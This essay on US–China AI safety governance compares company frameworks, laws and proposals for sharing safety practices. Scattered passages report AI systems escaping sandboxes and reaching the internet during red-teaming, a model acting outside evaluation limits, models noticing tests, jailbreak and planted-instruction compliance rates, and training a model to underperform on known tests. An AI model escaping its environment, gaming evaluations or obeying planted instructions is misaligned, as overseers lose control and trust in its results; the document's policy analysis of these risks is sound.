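The automated research threshold is hard to define. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so progress is 9-fold. At double the speed, two such years would fit into one, and progress would be 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by mid-November.

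OpenAI has two frameworks. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that OpenAI rates "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. It was also preparing another version of its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements. It uses the compute thresholds in those laws, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

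Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For advanced AI research abilities, the company also plans a review before large-scale internal use.

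All three companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

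### The laws behind the frameworks

Company frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. China's rules developed separately.

| Law | Main trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training compute above 10^26; fullest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
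| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Similar duties; report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Training compute above 10^25 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report to the EU's AI Office |
| China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023 | A public service that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator |

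Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own safety framework, which is a small amount for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes safety commitments enforceable but lets each company choose its own.

The European rules have a threshold of 10^25 operations, which probably covers many of the Claude models that California's threshold does not. They also apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, and the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European code, but none of these Chinese developers were among its first signatories in 2025. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January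 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

The US government has also intervened without a public rule. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system under which the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese developers can face fewer restrictions in the American market than American developers do.

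### Frameworks and filing rules in China

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but its filing rules mainly concern the content those services provide to the public. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A provider must have a bank of questions that its service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so a developer could complete the example run of 50,000 chips and use the model for AI research without having to file.

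The AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to what a common procedure would need. Chinese standards bodies published its second version in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. It covers the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping with weapons, and recommends grading risks by severity. But it is guidance, and it sets no compute threshold at which a developer must test or stop.

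The most detailed Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The American frameworks have a similar structure, which could make it easier to agree on a common version. But the framework does not come from the big Chinese companies, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have no duty to follow it.

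Chinese companies have made more general promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments under China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about risks. The commitments set no capability thresholds at which a company has to stop. Zhipu had also signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which included setting such thresholds.

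These companies' publications about individual models are uneven. DeepSeek's article on R1 in *Nature* (2025) included safety tests. It rated the model moderately safe by itself and safer with an additional filtering system, which users who download the weights can leave out. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) compared the model's resistance to harmful requests with that of other Chinese models. Both give useful evidence about a finished model, but neither specifies what result would have made the company stop training.

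### Six differences from a common procedure

| Question | American company frameworks | Chinese rules and commitments | Common procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer | The regulator for filing; companies and institutes for voluntary promises | Both governments, with advice from developers |
| What triggers it? | Mostly a dangerous capability in the developer's own tests | Mostly the launch of a public service | An agreed amount of compute or level of capability |
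| Who judges the result? | The developer's executives, sometimes with outside reviewers | The regulator for filing; otherwise the developer | Evaluators chosen by each government, using agreed pass marks |
| Who can change it? | The developer | The regulator, or whoever made the promise | The two governments together |
| What if a rival ignores it? | The developer may relax some safeguards | The regulator can act within China | The other government can object or suspend its own duties |
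| What can outsiders see? | Public reports with redactions | A list of filed services and some test results | Notices, results, halts and agreed totals |

A company that writes its own safety rules has a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving regulation to the industry and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing how to slow it. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. Even a sincere executive has trouble judging whether a test result justifies losing the lead.

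At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receive the decision afterwards and have to approve it only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside review is compulsory if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but can't stop a training run.

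Outsiders can still learn a great deal from company reports. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and must disclose every redaction. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims and gives the evidence for each. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models noticing tests more often than the company believes. But a common procedure would require the safety case earlier, before staff started using a model. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

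### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this promise, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment.

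Anthropic gave up the commitment because of competition it expected from other developers. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what its rivals do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the automated research threshold, it will delay as needed to make a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily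 delay anything. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but outsiders can't make it do so.

Other frameworks also let a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has written that adopting the measures in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Each clause is reasonable for a company that can't control its rivals, but together they mean that one careless release in either country could give several developers grounds to lower their standards.

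Some changes have causes other than competition. In 2024, Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible. It also dropped a numerical safety margin because nobody could predict capabilities well enough to apply it. Both decisions may have been good, but in each case the company itself rewrote a rule it had trouble meeting.

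### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, companies accepted delays that no law required. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

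OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, during this second pause, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would apply a safety case during training, earlier than most company rules do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

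Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

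These delays are good evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety, but weaker evidence that company rules are enough. OpenAI decided for itself when its 12-day pause would end, and the August and September pauses both followed failures. OpenAI has since argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants developers to adopt common limits, as Pachocki proposed, and supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

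### When a developer would wait only if its rival did

A simple example helps explain why a company might support a rule for everyone but not follow it alone. Suppose two developers each decide whether to wait 70 days before using a new model for AI research. A developer that waits loses *c*. If only one skips the wait, it gains an advantage *L* and the other loses the same amount. If either skips, both suffer expected harm *D* each, because one dangerous model can hurt people in both countries.

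The table gives one developer's payoffs for *c* = 2, *L* = 3 and two possible values of *D*. The numbers are invented, and higher payoffs are better.

| Developer | Rival | Payoff | If *D* = 8 | If *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | −*c* | −2 | −2 |
| Skips | Waits | *L* − *D* | −5 | −1 |
| Waits | Skips | −*c* − *L* − *D* | −13 | −9 |
| Skips | Skips | −*D* | −8 | −4 |

With *D* = 8, the developer prefers to wait if its rival waits, because −2 is better than −5, and to skip if its rival skips. A promise to wait could hold if each side trusted the other to keep it.

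With *D* = 4, the developer gains by skipping even if its rival waits, because −1 is better than −2. The rival has the same incentive, so both skip and get −4, although both would prefer the −2 they would get if they both waited. In general, a developer keeps its promise if *D* is greater than *c* + *L*, and cheats if *D* is smaller. If *D* is smaller than *c*, waiting isn't worthwhile even if both do it.

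Beliefs about the danger are therefore very important. Officials who think loss of control is likely mainly need reassurance that the other country will wait too, while those who think it is remote have a reason to cheat, and the other side knows this. Penalties can change the result. If the rival detects cheating with probability *p* and can impose a penalty *F*, the developer keeps its promise when *D* + *pF* is greater than *c* + *L*. With *D* = 4 and a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above 2 is enough.

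In this model no developer would wait alone, yet Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of this kind. The model leaves out the reward for a good reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If this reward is worth 1.5, a developer gains by waiting alone for 14 days but not for 70, because the 14-day wait is a fifth as long and so lowers its payoff by about 1 instead of 5.

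Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters). A company probably gains less from good behaviour when its rivals are in the other country, since far fewer researchers are choosing between Anthropic and DeepSeek than between Anthropic and OpenAI.

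### How American and Chinese practice compares

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the best-known comparison of company practice. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. The experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers.

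| Company | Country | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The three Chinese companies scored poorly, and xAI and Meta scored about the same as they did. The gap between Google DeepMind and xAI was almost five times the gap between xAI and Alibaba. A common standard would therefore have required large changes from some American companies too. The index also gives credit for disclosure, so it may underrate a company that takes precautions without publishing them. It predates Anthropic's February change and all the pauses of 2026.

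In September 2025 CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

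These differences are large, and CAISI being an agency of a rival government is not enough reason to dismiss them. But they concern one Chinese developer's models from 2025. We can also learn little from them about the training run, since a company could have tested a model carefully and still released it with weak safeguards. For a common procedure, it would be more useful to know whether DeepSeek ran such tests before release and what it decided to do about the results.

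Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests gave less support to the idea of a simple national divide. In July 2025 the laboratory applied its framework to models from both countries and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are out of date because newer models are far more capable, but they show that a Chinese institution can apply the same lines to American and Chinese models.

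### What companies do better than governments

A company can change its rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes loosened or narrowed a rule, but others corrected problems, such as a research threshold that readers had interpreted in two ways. If the United States and China had to negotiate every correction, a mistaken definition could stay in force for years.

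Companies also know their own systems in more detail than a regulator does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the isolated systems it trains in. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. An official who wrote a rule that simply required "isolation" might not have thought of communication between tasks.

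Companies can also experiment. Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, though it had only moderate confidence that this would work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Requiring every developer to build such a system would have been unwise before anyone knew whether it was possible.

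A common procedure could keep much of this freedom by setting the tests, pass marks and stopping conditions while letting developers choose the safeguards. Its drafters could also learn from developers' experiments. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, should give some indication of how much evaluators can find in two weeks and whether a joint rule would need 60 days or more.

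## The case for exchanging a limited set of safety practices

Many American and Chinese experts would start with a safety exchange rather than common rules. The two countries would share testing methods, lessons from incidents and views on where danger begins, while their companies kept competing. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices on testing comes close to this, so a safety exchange probably has the best chance of happening soon. The main objection is that safety knowledge often improves models in general, so each side could be helping its competitor.

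### What supporters want to exchange

Just before the May summit, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, proposed three measures in Hass and Chan's written interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* He wanted nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency line, which the governments have since agreed to set up. The guidelines would help prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restrictive model in either country.

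In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An attacker who could choose between them would use DeepSeek's model. Cutting the American figure from 8% to 1% would not hinder this attacker, but if American advice helped DeepSeek cut its figure to 20%, the chance that the model complies with the attacker's request would fall by almost four-fifths. Helping the developer with weaker safeguards can therefore protect Americans more than the same effort at home.

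In the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) suggest that the two countries share how to run tests but withhold the tests' content. The two countries could discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, or how to run laboratory studies safely with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. Each side would keep secret the tactics that make models misbehave and the biological or chemical knowledge that marks the start of real danger. Knight and Singer would also have them share general approaches to external safeguards, such as content filters, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings.

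That last restriction is a problem for open-weight models, because users can leave the filters out. The safeguards that are safest to share would therefore be least effective on the models that most worry Americans. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and want the two countries to work on it together. They also want the countries to exchange alignment methods, which train a model to do what its developers and users intend.

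Sun (2026) of Tsinghua University proposes common ways to grade and assess cross-border risks in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. Sun hopes the two countries will see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. On military AI, Sun would build on existing statements of principle rather than rush into technical cooperation. Sun's colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants a joint working group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods, pre-release testing and incident reporting. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports similar exchanges if they are reciprocal. According to aisafetychina, Cai says China would not accept a passive role in compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone.

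Both sides would have something to offer. Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face breach. China also has years of practice registering and testing AI services, and Chinese developers have incidents of their own to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation.

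*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the general approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other did. Talking would still help, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race. An official's assurance that China takes a risk "very seriously" proves little, but detailed discussion often reveals whether the official's experts have thought about the risk. Sheehan accepts that evidence of understanding doesn't guarantee action.

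An exchange also creates few opportunities to cheat, since nobody has promised to adopt the practices they hear about. For the same reason, it can't directly help a developer that would wait only if its rival did, but it could help indirectly by changing beliefs about the danger. In the last section's example, a developer keeps a promise to wait only if it puts the expected harm from a dangerous model above 5. Evidence from a rival's incident might raise its estimate from 4 to 8.

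Supporters disagree about how quickly to proceed. At a Brookings event in October, Chan recommended "selective sharing" that starts with limited information about incidents, including what is already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on harder questions, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, preferred to discuss standards and principles. He thought it too early for an arms-control approach because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

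### Where American and Chinese documents agree

An exchange is easier to start on subjects that both sides already take seriously. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find such subjects. Most of the documents date from 2023 or later. The researchers collected them in April 2024 from a digital policy database, a Concordia AI report and companies' own publications. They left out local rules, international declarations and think tank reports because they wanted to know how governments and companies describe AI to audiences at home.

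The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and sorted the relevant passages by risk or method of governance. This produced 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations. Two of the researchers then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved any differences between their ratings through discussion. They did not calculate how often their first ratings matched, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on who did the rating.

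| Agreement | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
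| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Most of the strong agreement is on relatively safe subjects. The documents differ more on dangerous capabilities, even where they use similar words. A Chinese government-linked institute tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but it classed such answers as forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the test is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. The two governments could therefore both say they test for chemical dangers when one counts refusals and the other measures how much a model helps an attacker. An exchange of test methods would be most useful where such a misunderstanding is likely.

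Both countries' documents also stress preventing the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend official talks on dangerous-capability evaluations and on keeping advanced AI from non-state groups. They would leave ordinary product safety to international standards bodies.

The ratings are now out of date. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from executive branch documents, especially President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese policy has since moved closer to American concerns, and the September 2025 governance framework covers weapons and loss of control. The two sides probably still mean different things by testing, because China's filing rules still focus on content.

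### What unofficial talks have produced

Some of this exchange already happens through Track II dialogues, in which experts meet without negotiating for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems.

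*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li published by China Focus, describes other results. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety published in mid-2025, has 88 signatories from 11 countries. Brookings and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and written a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. At Fudan University on 10 March 2026, Chinese scholars and researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum compared their countries' rules for frontier AI and discussed international coordination.

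These talks have survived a trade war and two changes of president, partly because private foundations pay for many of them. They have been much less successful at influencing policy. According to China Focus, the Americans who attend have little contact with the people who brief Congress on AI, and there is no way for the glossary to be used in the work of NIST, the US standards agency. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether they are giving their own views. Xiao adds that researchers worry about trouble with later travel or academic exchanges.

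No public evidence shows that any of these meetings changed how a company trained a model. They may be more useful for supplying official talks with people who know the subject. At Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chips. Knight and Singer suggest including members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

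### How safety knowledge can help a rival

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* supports contact between experts but warns of three ways that technical cooperation could strengthen Chinese AI.

Some safety methods can directly improve a model's capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use this method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Few capability methods have produced such an obvious improvement so cheaply.

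A developer can also use a test to design training material. For example, if a test measures whether a model can break into a computer network, a developer can train the model on similar tasks until it succeeds. Finally, safety research can lead to unexpected discoveries. Studies of models' inner workings, done to check whether the models are safe, have occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers with fewer chips.

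RAND also worries that better safety methods would let Chinese organisations adopt AI faster, because a more controllable model is easier to trust with military or other critical work. Suppose a safety method cuts the chance of a serious accident by 25% each time a model is used for such work. If users respond by giving the model a third more of this work, the expected number of accidents is unchanged, since 0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1.

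The example of two developers deciding whether to wait shows when this effect is most harmful. Suppose a shared method halves the expected harm from 8 to 4. If both developers were keeping a promise to wait, each would now gain by breaking it, and when both did, their payoffs would fall from −2 to −4. If both were already skipping the wait, their payoffs would improve from −8 to −4. The United States and China have no agreement to wait, so their situation is closer to the second case, which favours sharing.

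RAND accepts that Chinese researchers might discover most of the same methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. It therefore prefers exchanges on nontechnical subjects such as risk management, incident reporting, definitions of red lines and how to run a safety institute. The United States could also learn from China on these subjects, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

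Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sharing such a method is worthwhile unless a 1% gain in the rival's capability does more harm than a 12.5% gain in its safety does good. People who fear an accident most and people who fear Chinese power most could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether to share it.

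### Four areas of cooperation, rated for risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to answer that question. It assesses each area of research for four risks: that cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up or move ahead, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

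| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

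**Verification** here means research into ways to confirm claims about an AI system or data centre. A method for confirming how much compute a run used is unlikely to improve the model. Joint work could still reveal details of chips or security systems, or let one side hide a flaw in the tools that later helps it fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

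**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices, such as a safety framework, a common definition of an incident or a standard for protecting weights. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, though countries sometimes steer international standards to suit their own companies.

**Infrastructure** includes shared computing clusters and research software. A partner could divert the computers to harmful work, and connecting them to existing systems could expose how those systems operate. General software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, is less risky because it reveals much less.

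Evaluations are riskier to share than they first appear, because testers have to find the best performance a model can give, and the techniques they use can also make models more capable. One early technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A dangerous-capability evaluation can also contain specialist knowledge about weapons, and it gives anyone who wants to build the capability a way to measure progress.

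Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the best areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't advise against working on the other two, which are riskier. In the plans now under discussion, Bessent, Xiao, and Knight and Singer all put testing near the top of the list, even though it is one of the riskier areas. Knight and Singer suggest sharing the method but not the content, which would reduce the risk.

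The ratings are the researchers' judgements and are not based on measurements of how much any exchange helped a rival. They also leave out the benefits of exchange. Both sides can learn little from a protocol that records only what they already know, although more companies might use that knowledge as a result. The four areas don't include alignment training, where the argument about capability is most serious.

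### Five things one side might hand over

The word "evaluation" covers both a description of a laboratory study and the questions testers ask the model, so it makes more sense to decide item by item what to exchange.

| Item | What the other side learns | How it could misuse this | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | What a model did and how people noticed | Copying the attack, if the report includes the technique | Share without the technique |
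| Test protocol | Who takes part, what they do and how to score it | Measuring progress towards a dangerous ability | Share the design; hold back ways of drawing out the ability |
| Test questions | Exactly what the testers look for | Training a model to pass, or to hide an ability | Keep secret |
| Alignment training method | How to make a model refuse, obey or report honestly | Building a more useful product or a more obedient weapon | Measure first, then decide |
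| Weights | The whole model | Running it, retraining it, removing its safeguards | Leave out |

Even incident reports need editing. Chan would share examples of the prompts people use to try to misuse a model, but some of those prompts will be the tactics that Knight and Singer want to withhold. A report could instead describe the kind of attack and how to detect it, and leave out the prompt's exact wording until developers in both countries have fixed the weakness.

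Sharing test questions could also make later test results less believable, because a Chinese or American developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer badly on purpose and appear safe. This would defeat much of the purpose of the exchange.

An agreement hardly needs to cover model weights, because the Chinese companies that publish their weights have already let American testers study them. American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Chinese officials might reasonably say that China has shared more than it has received. Americans might reply that publishing the weights of dangerous models is not a safety practice.

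Supporters of exchange disagree most about alignment training. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment and on controlling models, arguing that better techniques give no country a lasting advantage. It adds that American publication could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use the methods in open models that people download worldwide. RAND would avoid technical methods, and Knight and Singer rule out anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

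### When the United States shared warhead locks

Several supporters of an exchange point to the Cold War. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the transfer of nuclear safety and security technologies between states. One case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a warhead without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding, write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to prevent an unauthorised detonation, and early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

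Similar cooperation with China and Pakistan ran into difficulty. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts, although other conditions favoured sharing. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. This concern that a safety measure would encourage risk-taking helped persuade the US government to withhold a safety device.

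Protecting nuclear material was easier to discuss, because guards, fences and inventories reveal less about a warhead than its lock does. The United States helped Russia secure its material after the Soviet Union collapsed. It also cooperated with China on civil nuclear safety and security, and the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing ten years ago. According to the American non-profit NTI (2026), competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

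The comparison with AI is weakest on the technology itself. Alignment training can make a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead's explosion larger. A test designed for this year's models may also miss what next year's can do, while a lock keeps working for years. An AI exchange would have to continue indefinitely, so the relationship between experts would matter even more than it did for the locks.

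The two countries are also more evenly matched in AI than they were in nuclear science. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States was pre-eminent in every nuclear field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. In AI, according to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks in October, down from 9% in May. The United States therefore has a smaller lead to protect and can expect more in return for what it shares.

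### Whether published safety methods raise capability

*ReSI* (2026) gives some direct evidence. It applied a safety training method to four models, two from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both Chinese models and a third model, Safin, kept or improved their scores on a hard science test. Their scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between -0.9 and +2.3 percentage points. The fourth model, Ministral, lost more on reasoning and knowledge than the other three. All four became slightly worse at following instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

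The two Chinese models also answered a larger share of harmless questions. Alibaba's rate rose from 96.0% to 98.8%, and DeepSeek's from 96.4% to 98.4%. That would be a small commercial benefit, since customers dislike a model that refuses reasonable requests. But the rate fell by 2.8 points for the other two models. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

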